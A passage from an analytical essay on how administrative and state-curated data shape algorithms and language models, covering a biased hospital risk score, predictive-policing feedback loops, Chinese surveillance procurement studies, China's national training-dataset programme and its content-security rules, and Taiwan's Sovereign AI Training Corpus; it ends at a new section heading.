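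The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new label combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had done much less to reduce the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled at the hospital, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

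The better label is still an administrative record, so a condition counts only if someone has diagnosed it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in health may be larger than the measured one. These patients received their scores in the mid-2010s, before a 2024 US health department rule required providers and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by scoring tools like this one.

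### Arrests and crimes

An arrest record requires an offence, an officer who learns of it and a decision to make an arrest. The likelihood that an offence leads to a record depends heavily on the type of offence. Police learn of most murders, and insurance gives car owners a reason to report a theft. A drug purchase has no victim to phone the police, so whether it leads to an arrest record depends on where officers are looking.

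In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a federal health survey. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives figures from that work. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and an area chosen at random had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use in the two areas was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. If these estimates are right, a drug crime in the heavily recorded area was about 56 times as likely to enter the police files as one in the other area.

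The estimates could be far off. They apply survey answers to a synthetic population, and they cover only drug use, while police records also include dealing, which may be more concentrated. But even a tenfold error would leave a gap of more than five to one. A model trained on these files learns to predict what police will record. Anyone who reads its output as a map of crime is substituting police records for crime, as the hospital substituted spending for need.

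### How patrols and records feed each other

Selective recording gets worse if police use the records to decide where to look next. Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add a ball of that colour.

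Suppose that A and B have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the officer goes to A two days out of three. After two recorded crimes, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. In the long run, the share of red balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. In general, the final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. A force that begins with nine records from A and one from B will therefore, on average, keep sending 90% of its patrols to A, although the two areas have the same crime rate.

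If the crime rates differ at all, the end result is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime. Getting close to that limit can take extremely long. B's records grow roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, so an urn that started with one ball of each colour would typically need billions of recorded crimes before B held 90% of it. When two areas are this similar, the more realistic worry is that the force's starting records will keep skewing its patrols. Patrols shift to the busier area faster when the gap in crime rates is wider and old records expire. In a simulation with Oakland's figures, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, runs over 1,000 days converged on sending every patrol to the busiest area.

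Calls from residents help because they come in no matter where officers are patrolling. Suppose crime is twice as common in B as in A, and the police give residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight. B then has 67% of the crime, and the paper's formula gives it 73% of the patrols, which is still too many but far from a runaway.

To correct the records, the police draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and keep the record only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose the urn is 90% red and the true crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B. Over 1,000 days, the officer makes about 900 visits to A and finds 90 crimes, and makes 100 visits to B and finds 20. In the raw records, A has four and a half times as much crime as B. Under the rule, the police keep 10% of A's records, which is 9, and 90% of B's, which is 18. The ratio is now 1 to 2, which matches the true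 rates.

This applies the 1/*s* correction for selection bias by discarding records instead of weighting them. Survey statisticians call the weighted version the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works here because a police force, unlike the builder of a web corpus, knows how often it looked in each place. The rule wastes 83 of the 110 records in the example, and it cannot correct for areas that officers never visit.

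Ensign and colleagues also tested the rule on PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities used to choose patrol areas. They changed only the program's input, by filtering the records going into it. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's original recommendations for Oakland varied widely from run to run. With the filter, they stayed around the right shares but were still noisy.

The mathematics rests on the assumption that officers find crime at its true local rate and that residents report it at that rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed, and warn that their correction may fail if the assumption is wrong. The relevance of the work is also disputed, since PredPol's makers said that they predicted only offences that victims tend to report, such as burglary and car theft, and not drug crime. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew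 Valasik and George Mohler published a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. The analysts also worked from police data, so the trial shows only that the software was no worse than existing practice, which may have had a feedback loop of its own.

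Place-based prediction of this kind has since declined. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, EU law has banned using profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban doesn't cover predictions about places.

Officials may also falsify records, a possibility the urn model leaves out. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), a post on an academic blog, argues that officials manipulate statistics whenever their careers depend on the numbers, and that machine learning is very unlikely to solve this political problem. Feedback loops should also last longer under authoritarian rule, because fewer people can openly criticise the results. The argument is plausible, but the best evidence on state data in an authoritarian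 country suggests a commercial benefit.

### Police video and Chinese facial recognition

Companies with access to government records can build products that other companies can't. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measures this effect in China, where police forces hire private firms to process video from street cameras. The firms may then reuse the video, or the algorithms they trained on it, in products for shops and other private customers.

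Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to an official register of new software. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the local prefecture, a unit of government below the province, had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median when it awarded the contract. Other police contracts were "data-scarce". Their main equation is

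yᵢₜ = Σ β₁ₜ(Tᵢₜ × Dataᵢ) + Σ β₂ₜTᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the number of commercial products that firm i has released by period t. The Tᵢₜ terms mark the time before or after the firm's first police contract, and Dataᵢ is 1 if that contract was data-rich. The α terms control for anything that affected all firms in a period, such as a national subsidy, and the γ terms control for fixed differences between firms. β₁ is then the extra output that follows a data-rich contract.

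Three years after the contract, this extra output was 1.9 commercial products (95% interval about 0.8 to 2.9), or 20% of the level before the contract. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. A data-scarce contract was followed by an increase of about 5.8 commercial products, so most of the growth after a police contract occurred regardless of how many cameras the prefecture had.

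β₁ measures the effect of data only if, among firms with police contracts, nothing else that changes a firm's output is correlated with the number of cameras. Firms that won data-rich contracts started with more capital, an average of $35 million against $20 million for the others, and had already released more software. The firm terms remove such differences if they are constant over time, and the two groups' output did not diverge before the contracts. The result also holds after controlling for the firms' earlier output and the contract's value, and after excluding Beijing, Shanghai and contracts in a firm's home province. The estimate could still be biased if a firm was about to increase its output for some unrecorded reason and won a contract in a well-surveilled city because of it.

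The study also relies on proxies. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman never observed a firm receiving video, so they used cameras per person as a proxy for access. They measured innovation by counting products, and the neural network that sorted these by type of customer was right 72% of the time. Their explanation, that one algorithm serves both police and shops, fits the results, but Yang called it "our speculation" in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). The researchers also note that giving data to chosen firms might discourage others from entering the market, which a comparison between contract winners would not detect.

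### Unrest and procurement

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, examines why police forces buy the technology and whether it works. It counts 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using an international database of news reports. In the quarter after unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

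Unrest and rising AI purchases might share a cause, such as an economic shock. The paper therefore makes a second estimate using only the unrest that local weather predicts on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This assumes that weather affects AI purchases only through unrest. The second estimate is 0.38, but the procedure splits the data at random. The median over 100 splits is 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

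To test whether the purchases reduce protests, the paper looks at weather that usually leads to more of them. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on protests in prefectures whose police had bought one standard deviation more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that well-run prefectures just buy more technology and have fewer protests. Some other police measure that goes along with AI purchases could still explain part of the result, because the amount of AI police have isn't close to random, as the weather is.

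Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years, roughly half of them commercial, and their chance of starting to export tripled. A stricter test compares them with firms that won contracts from non-police bodies in places with as much unrest. The police contractors' advantage is again about 10 products, but controlling for firm size and contract value reduces it to 4, with a standard error of 3.8. Beraja, Kao and colleagues reply that the contract's value is one of the ways procurement helps a firm, so controlling for it removes part of the real effect. When they use unrest predicted from the weather, the controlled estimate is also about 4 products, but clearly above zero. The evidence for a positive effect looks solid, but the size of the estimate depends a good deal on such choices of method.

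Later writers mostly dispute how far the findings on political control extend. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points to the 2022 Chinese protests against lockdowns, which grew over months despite surveillance and censorship. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that every predictive system needs a threshold for action. A low threshold leads police to harass harmless people, who may then turn against the government, but raising it means police miss real opponents. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, accepts that AI reduces the party's need for human officers but expects people to stay unpredictable, especially when officials cause hardship. These arguments are compatible with a one-quarter reduction in weather-driven unrest, because many protests would still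 take place.

### American photo collections

The US government shaped face recognition earlier and more directly, by giving researchers the photographs. Raji and Fried's *About Face* (2021) surveys more than a hundred face datasets going back to 1976. An important one is FERET, which the Defense Department funded between 1993 and 1996. It contained 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people who posed for them. Before FERET, research groups had mostly tested their methods on their own small collections, so nobody could compare the results.

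Official tests soon drew on photographs taken for other purposes. A 2002 test of commercial face recognition products used about 121,000 pictures of some 37,000 Mexicans who had applied for American visas, and other government collections consisted of arrest photographs. These sources helped define the researchers' problem as matching a face looking straight at the camera against a list of known people, which is what border officers and police need to do.

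The government lost its lead as a supplier of training data once researchers could collect photographs from the web. In 2014 Facebook trained its DeepFace system on 4.4 million photographs of its own users. Government photographs were still important for testing. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, ran 189 algorithms on 18 million official photographs and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some racial groups as for others. Several algorithms from China had low rates of false matches on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data mattered, though the agency had not seen that data. The most accurate algorithms in that test had much smaller gaps, and the agency now publishes demographic results for each new algorithm it tests.

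### From single-purpose systems to general models

Each of these systems has a single task: the hospital's program predicts a cost, PredPol picks places for police to patrol, and a face-recognition system reports a match. The first two were built to predict a quantity taken from administrative records, so they reproduced the flaws in those records. Police files make up little, if any, of a language model's corpus. Information recorded by police reaches the model mostly second-hand, through crime statistics and news stories, and the corpus also includes articles that dispute them. The closest equivalent to a proxy label is in post-training, where an annotator's approval is used as a measure of an answer's quality.

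The Chinese studies count products. They are good evidence that a state can influence which systems companies build, but they do not measure what any system favours. Street video may make a firm better at recognising faces, but it contains no arguments about protest or policing that a text model could learn. SenseTime, which has sold facial recognition to Chinese police, released a language model in 2023. If that model leans towards the government's views, the more likely causes are its training text, its post-training and Chinese regulation. China's national programme for training datasets, by contrast, targets the training material directly.

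Language models have also begun to write administrative records. Since 2024 Axon, an American maker of police body cameras, has sold software that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. A California law signed in 2025 requires police to disclose when they use AI to write reports. If a developer trained a later model on those reports, the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe could appear in text. Their correction would be hard to apply, because a police force knows how often it patrolled a street but not how likely the software was to leave out a given detail.

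## China's national programme for training datasets

China's central government set up the National Data Administration in 2023 to get more use out of the data that companies and public bodies hold. An early plan, for 2024 to 2026, called for more data from manufacturing, farming, transport, finance, research and health care, and for large industry-specific AI models trained on that data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the plan into English as *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees censorship of the Chinese internet, helped write the plan and so has been involved in the programme since its early days.

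### What the June 2026 plan contains

On 3 June 2026 the National Data Administration issued a plan for AI training datasets. The text, in Yicai's *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026), lists 19 priority fields: scientific research, manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, finance, health care, education, e-commerce, human resources, culture and tourism, emergency management, weather services, green development, public security, city management, housing, natural resources and social credit. It adds five areas of innovation: low-altitude aviation (mostly drones), robots, self-driving vehicles, ocean technology and biomanufacturing. Hoffman's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026), gives the same count.

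Social credit, which covers official records of whether people and firms pay their debts and obey regulations, was added after the April draft. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality* (2026) shows that the draft had only 18 fields. News, history and politics are not on the list. The closest fields are education, and culture and tourism.

The administration wants "chain leaders", companies or institutions at the head of a supply chain, to do much of the dataset building. The plan encourages them to form consortia with their suppliers and customers and to open the results to smaller firms. Universities, research institutes, trade associations and data-service companies can also take part. The administration and 26 ministries had already picked 72 chain leaders and set 140 dataset projects in 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao,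 2025), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

The plan does not specify who checks the datasets. It assigns evaluation to "relevant units", which are to use common standards and tools to inspect the data and test whether it improves a model. Other evaluators across the country are supposed to accept the result. The administration also wants government buyers to cite the standards in their tenders, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to comply. Builders have some influence over the standards. When the Shanghai Data Bureau (2025) invited bids for two-year pilot projects, it required every project to test the national documents on format, classification and quality.

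A national management system, officially described as "physically distributed, logically centralised", is meant to link the catalogues and the lists of what people are offering or looking for, while the data stays where it is. Hoffman reports that a research institute under the administration's guidance began a public trial on 29 April 2026. Officials can use the platform to monitor dataset construction, suppliers can publish datasets and have them assessed, and users can search. Hoffman also says the platform is intended to aggregate data from across government for training, which goes further than the plan's wording.

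The April draft included a promise to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright". The final version mentions only improving the rules and promoting the orderly use of copyrighted works. *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China, interprets this change as a sign that officials are struggling with intellectual property. Their indecision may affect developers' choice of text. Chinese copyright law does not protect statutes, court decisions or administrative documents, so official text is safer to use while the rules for books and newspapers remain vague.

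### What counts as a high-quality dataset

The June plan relies on technical documents that TC609, a national committee for data standards, issued in August 2025. In Hoffman's translation, they define a high-quality dataset as data that has been collected and processed, that developers can use directly to build and train AI models, and that can effectively improve a model's performance. The last condition makes quality depend on how performance is tested. A set of hospital notes might improve a model's score on medical questions but do nothing for its Chinese grammar, so whoever writes the evaluation has considerable influence over which data counts as high-quality.

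Guidance from the National Data Administration, also from August 2025, lists five dimensions of data quality: large scale, robust security, a correct viewpoint, good results and wide application. All but the correct viewpoint would suit a dataset in any country. The word "correct" has a political history in China. For decades, the Communist Party has told journalists to maintain the "correct guidance of public opinion", meaning guidance in line with the Party's position. An engineer could still read "correct viewpoint" as little more than factual accuracy.

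The committee's quality indicators make that reading less plausible. They bar illegal content, of which they list four kinds: content that violates socialist core values, discriminatory content, commercial violations, and content that infringes other people's rights. The core values are twelve words that the Party adopted in 2012, among them patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. These words are too general to filter a corpus with, but the four kinds match four headings in a 2024 security document for generative AI, which gives more detail on the first. It includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image and promoting separatism, as well as terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred.

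The 2025 documents also sort datasets into three classes.

| Class | Knowledge it holds | Typical sources | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What the public can follow without special training | Encyclopedias, internet platforms | Low |
| Industry general knowledge | What needs a professional background | Academic papers, industry reports, official documents | Low |
| Industry professional knowledge | What needs deep professional and operational experience | An organisation's internal business systems | High |

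The June plan's definition covers only the two industry classes, not general knowledge, which is the class that most resembles the web text in a chatbot's pretraining data. So the most prominent document in China's dataset programme is mostly not about the material a language model would pick up opinions from.

### Security rules for training text

Rules from the cybersecurity authorities deal with that material more directly. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and its standards body, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has separate requirements for pretraining data and for the data developers use to tune a model afterwards. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45652, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. CSET, which translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology*,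 notes that the draft uses "security" to cover physical safety and disinformation but also "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

The best-known sampling thresholds come from the security document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. Developers must assess each source before collecting from it, and exclude the whole source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". They must check again after collection, using the same limit. People must also read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96% of these must pass. If developers also use keyword lists or classifiers, they must check at least 10% of the corpus this way, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

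The check on the whole corpus is fairly tolerant, allowing 160 failures in 4,000. If 3% of a corpus were prohibited material, readers would expect to find about 120 bad items, give or take 11, and the corpus would almost always pass. At 5%, they would expect about 200, and the corpus would pass roughly once in 500 attempts. A corpus of a billion documents could therefore pass with 30 million prohibited ones in it, so criticism of the government would be rarer but still present.

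The rule about sources is blunter because it can exclude a whole site. Suppose a news site has 100,000 articles and 6,000 of them break the rules. The developer has to drop the entire site, including the other 94,000 articles, among them football reports and recipes. Anything that appears only on that site is then missing from the training data. A state newspaper with no prohibited articles is included in full. The category of unhealthy information also covers clickbait, celebrity gossip and sexual innuendo, so a tabloid could fail as easily as a dissident magazine. Even so, Chinese-language news sites based abroad seem especially likely to be excluded, along with accounts of events that only they carried.

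### What the totals count

The National Data Administration publishes figures on the programme's growth. Hoffman quotes its count for mid-2025, Gao gives the total at the end of 2025, and Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) has the latest figure.

| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 petabytes | about 11 terabytes |
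| December 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 petabytes | about 9 terabytes |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 petabytes | about 13 terabytes |

The volume rose by more than 60% between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so over a third of the total appeared in those three months. The figures don't separate newly collected data from old data that has been cleaned up and registered, or show how many datasets overlap or have been used to train a model. Gao reports that annotation work in seven pilot cities had served the development of 260 models by the end of 2025, but those models may have used very little of the total data.

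Most importantly, the national totals don't show how much of the data is text. *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), describes a large public corpus for language models that includes 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages. The national total is about 300,000 times that size. There isn't nearly enough Chinese text in existence to fill it, so most of it must be video, images, sensor readings and other bulky material. A text corpus could therefore change how every Chinese chatbot talks about politics and still be too small to noticeably affect the published total.

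The academy's corpus also contains 22 terabytes of English web pages, over four times the amount in Chinese. Developers who use it in those proportions train mainly on text written outside the reach of Chinese censors, though the developers may filter some of it out.

### Text made for language models

Chinese developers face a shortage of Chinese text. About 5% of the pages in Common Crawl are in Chinese, while more than 40% are in English. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* records that on 20 December 2023 a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body under the internet regulator, announced a first batch of Chinese text for training large models. The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, announced in September 2026, appears to belong to the same series.

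*Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a blog of translations from Chinese, presents version 4.0 as a remedy for the shortage. Cowhig presumes that the curators add books, magazines and government documents. Despite the post's title, Cowhig says only that ideologically suspect material "may be filtered out" in the process.

The first release is better documented because reporters examined it. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2024 that it drew heavily on regulations, policy documents and state media, and that one of its dozens of text files mentioned Xi Jinping more than 86,000 times. Such a corpus eases the shortage of Chinese text but also raises the share of official language in the supply. This could have happened without the curators removing any critical articles, because official publications were the easiest material to collect and the safest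 to approve.

People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper, has gone further by promoting a "mainstream values corpus" for aligning models with official values. Such a corpus would be tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so it would have the most influence in midtraining or post-training.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the programme affects a particular model. The companies behind China's leading models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the models' weights but not a full list of the training data. An announcement that a corpus is available doesn't show that a developer downloaded it, let alone how often the developer repeated it in training.

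### Ideological control or industrial policy

Hoffman argues that the June plan serves both economic development and the Party's "own social and political control", and that this control is built into the definition of quality and the terms for cataloguing, tracing and sharing data. Much of the argument is about surveillance. State-supervised data exchanges log every transaction, and the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to hand data to the police and state security when asked. Better links between agencies would also strengthen social credit and policing. These concerns are serious, but they are about what the state can learn about people and don't bear on the opinions that a language model expresses.

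For most of the data, there is a strong case for reading the programme as industrial policy. *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), from Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, lists datasets that developers wanted. Its entries on robotics and simulated worlds include first-person video of hands picking things up, three-dimensional design files, and force readings from robot grippers. The National Data Administration's first 104 exemplary datasets, from August 2025, included one on inspecting power plants, according to Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025), though another held public credit files. In Securities Times's *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上“优质数据引擎”*, the head of a state institute for the industrial internet says that a typical mid-sized smart factory has 1,200 to 1,500 data-producing points. China has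 more than six million manufacturing firms, and he says they have barely begun to use the data they collect.

Both interpretations can be right because the political rules barely constrain factories. Vibration readings from a turbine have no viewpoint and would pass the core-values test without review, but the same test would determine which essays could go into a collection on modern Chinese history. The security rules for text, and a few corpora small enough to fit on a shelf of hard drives, therefore matter much more to the values of language models than the 1,565 petabytes do.

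Public security and social credit are harder to classify. Datasets in these fields come from administrative records, and a model trained on them to rate people or flag suspects would adopt the agencies' categories, much as the American hospital program did with spending. The plan calls for builders to guard against bias and discrimination at every stage and to consider the needs of different groups, but it includes no test for either.

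All of this evidence consists of plans, rules and official totals, which show what officials want and forbid. But a model's answers depend on many other things. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have also required AI services themselves to uphold socialist core values, which companies can do through post-training or by blocking questions. If a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the cause was missing training text, post-training or a keyword filter.

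### Why local governments hold back

The plan assumes that public bodies will supply data. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, studied one city's attempt to do so. Two of them belong to a digital-governance laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the third works for a municipal data agency, so the team is well informed but not entirely independent. They held 14 focus groups with officials, public institutions and companies in an unnamed eastern provincial capital, and took part in the city's corpus-building from March to August 2025.

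The city had already opened a shared facility where more than 30 departments had trained models, and it had about 20 AI agents in service. But departments mostly worked on their own, and the researchers grouped the obstacles into four kinds: officials did not understand the task, did not want to do it, were not able to do it, or did not dare to.

Officials had spent years turning records into tables before they learned that language models could use the prose they had treated as a by-product. Many confused a corpus with a dataset or a knowledge base. Few departments were assessed on their corpus work, so progress depended on the enthusiasm of individual managers. At one hospital, no doctors labelled data, and the people who did so didn't understand the medicine. Old computer systems made cleaning the data expensive, and the same word could mean different things in different departments.

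Fear had the most influence on which data was released. Officials had no clear definition of sensitive content and did not know who should remove it, but they expected blame if something leaked. Companies were nervous too. One said they could buy plenty of data but did not know what they were allowed to do with it. The official licensing route for public data could take three to six months, which was considered quick, and sometimes took most of a year. Several companies therefore collected and processed much the same material separately.

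Wang and colleagues describe the four obstacles as a loop. Confusion lowers motivation, and low motivation leaves the work short of money and skill. Without the skill to check data reliably, officials see more risk and share less. This is the researchers' interpretation of interviews in one city, and they did not test it elsewhere. The city was chosen because it was ahead, so it can't show how the rest of the country is doing, although poorer cities are unlikely to find the work easier. The fieldwork came before the June 2026 plan, which addresses some of the complaints through measures such as common standards and shared tools. The April draft had also included a promise to protect officials who made honest mistakes.

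In a companion paper on the standards themselves, *AI-Ready Public Corpora*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ask what would make a corpus both fit for training and fit to be called public. They assert, but don't demonstrate, that a model learns a world view and value preferences from its corpus along with the language. They object that value alignment in the existing standards mostly stops at filtering out harmful content. In their view, the standards help developers make data more useful but don't settle whom the data should serve. They want corpora that actively promote the public interest. That could mean better coverage of people whom the market neglects, but under a government that claims to define the public interest, it could also mean more of the official line.

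Together, the two papers suggest that vague political rules hinder the industrial aims. An official who can't tell what counts as sensitive has good reason to withhold anything doubtful, such as complaints, hotline transcripts and records of disputes, even if no censor has objected. In the city the Fudan team studied, the most substantial collection nearing release came from more than 70 government websites and consisted of material the authorities had already decided to publish.

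## State data programmes in Taiwan, India, Britain and the United States

Taiwan has also built a corpus from text that its agencies had already written, but largely because of China. Taiwanese people write Chinese in traditional characters, while far more of the Chinese text online is in the simplified characters used in mainland China. In December 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened a Sovereign AI Training Corpus to give developers more text from Taiwan. "Sovereign AI" is a loose term for AI that a country can shape without depending on foreign companies.

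| | Taiwan: Sovereign AI Training Corpus | India: BHASHINI | Britain: National Data Library | United States: Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the list | The digital ministry | The programme and state governments | Ministers and the Government Digital Service | The White House and the Department of Energy |
| Who supplies the data | Over 200 agencies and a few private bodies | Volunteers and paid speakers | Public bodies | National laboratories, other agencies and research partners |
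| What is easy to supply | Reports and official documents | Speech in languages that a state government promotes | Statistics that are already open | Measurements and simulations |
| What is scarce | Books, news and conversation | Languages without official backing | Records that follow a person between services | Anything about society |
| Who can object | Copyright owners, by refusing | Speakers, by not taking part | Users and invited experts, through consultation | Owners of private or protected data |

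### The case for public money

The usual argument for state direction is that markets neglect unprofitable languages and subjects. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have too few, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. The post concludes that closing the gap will take deliberate investment.

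A company often has no reason to pay for speech data in a language with few speakers. Suppose that recording and transcribing enough speech costs $5 million in any language, and that a company expects to earn $1 per speaker. It would pay for Hindi, which has over 500 million speakers, but not for Konkani, which had about 2.3 million at India's 2011 census. The recordings could still be worth more than $5 million to Konkani speakers, for example by letting people who can't read use public services by phone, and any number of developers could use them. The company can't charge for most of these benefits, so a government has a reason to pay.

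This is a good argument for spending public money on data, but it doesn't settle who should choose the data. Officials may well choose data they already have or data their minister cares about.

### Taiwan's corpus

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, released a small language model that its developers had fine-tuned partly on example answers from China, converted into traditional characters. When users asked for the date of National Day, it gave 1 October, the date of China's National Day. The academy soon withdrew the model. The episode frightened people in Taiwan, but it is poor evidence about pretraining because the Chinese material was used in fine-tuning.

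The Control Yuan (監察院), which investigates Taiwan's government agencies, then held an inquiry. It found that the developers of TAIDE, a language model commissioned by the state, had obtained only 58 datasets from the public sector. The government's open-data site held just two of these in full. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had offered the team about 1,692 other datasets, but it used none of them. Most government open data consisted of statistics and lists, which are little use for teaching a model to write. The public Central News Agency asked the team for payment, while a private news site offered its articles free.

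Taiwan's science council estimated for the inquiry that simplified Chinese made up at most 2% of OpenAI's training data and traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. OpenAI does not publish these shares, so the numbers are informed guesses. With so little Chinese text in the data, China may not be the only influence to worry about. Lee-Feng Chien, an industry member of a cabinet committee, warned that English text was shaping ChatGPT's answers in Chinese and that Taiwanese users would gradually become Americanised.

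MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* says the corpus is meant for training models that fit Taiwan's "linguistic, cultural and life contexts". The Epoch Times's Taiwan edition reported that in December 2026 Hou Yi-hsiu, the deputy minister, described the corpus as the basis for Taiwan's existence in the world of AI. Before joining the government, Hou had told the Control Yuan that adapting a foreign model was like teaching a foreign student who never loses the accent.

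The ministry asks for continuous prose in traditional Chinese characters, written and checked by people. According to its March 2026 slides for local governments, the text should show Taiwan's cultural character and viewpoint on subjects including politics, history, folklore and wildlife. The slides list ten types of text, which include local gazetteers, festival leaflets, teaching materials, policy papers, research reports such as environmental impact assessments, and answers from city hotlines with the personal details removed.

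Agencies were to upload texts with no copyright problems in April and May 2026, and texts that needed checking in June and July. Taiwanese law gives no copyright protection to statutes or official documents, and official documents include speeches and press releases that civil servants write as part of their work. An agency can therefore release its own press releases immediately, but may need permission to release a contractor's report or a photographer's captions.

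The corpus opened with 600 million tokens, had passed 1.1 billion by March 2026, and held about 6.5 billion by 4 December, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion of these (54%), including research on water quality, climate and environmental protection. More than 200 other agencies and all the private suppliers provided the remaining 3 billion.

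The corpus is mostly about the environment, which the stated aim doesn't require, most likely because the environment ministry had the most suitable text ready. Environmental regulation produces long reports in continuous prose, and agencies commission many of them under contracts that can give the state the copyright. Everyday conversation would better show how people in Taiwan talk, but no agency has a large collection of it.

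A contest may have widened the imbalance. 數位發展部's *115 年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026), the ministry's award rules, ranks suppliers only by total tokens, so a long report on river sediment earns far more credit than a collection of Hakka songs. The contest ran from July to 31 October 2026, and the environment ministry won among central agencies. The broadcaster SETN had reported a total of just over 2 billion tokens that summer, so at least 1.5 billion of the environment ministry's tokens must have arrived later. The timing is consistent with the contest prompting them, but the prize was a certificate, and the environment ministry may have been preparing the reports anyway.

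Under the rules, tokens are counted with OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. If the December total uses the same tokenizer, 6.5 billion tokens is considerably less text in Chinese than in English.

Smaller contributions now make up less of the corpus because it has grown. When the Hakka Affairs Council added about 20 million tokens of poetry, teaching materials, interview transcripts and research, the corpus held just over 1.5 billion, according to MODA, so the Hakka material made up about 1.3% of it. The same texts now make up 0.3%. About a fifth of Taiwan's people identify as Hakka, although many of them mainly speak Mandarin. MODA reports that Academia Sinica's first batch came to 6.2 million tokens. The environment ministry has supplied more than 500 times as much text.

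Developers can correct this imbalance by reweighting the datasets, because the corpus records who supplied each one, but they can't add material that the agencies never had. If a developer kept a tenth of the environment ministry's text, 0.35 billion tokens of it would remain alongside the other 3 billion, and the ministry's share would fall from 54% to about 10%.

### Terms of use and reluctant publishers

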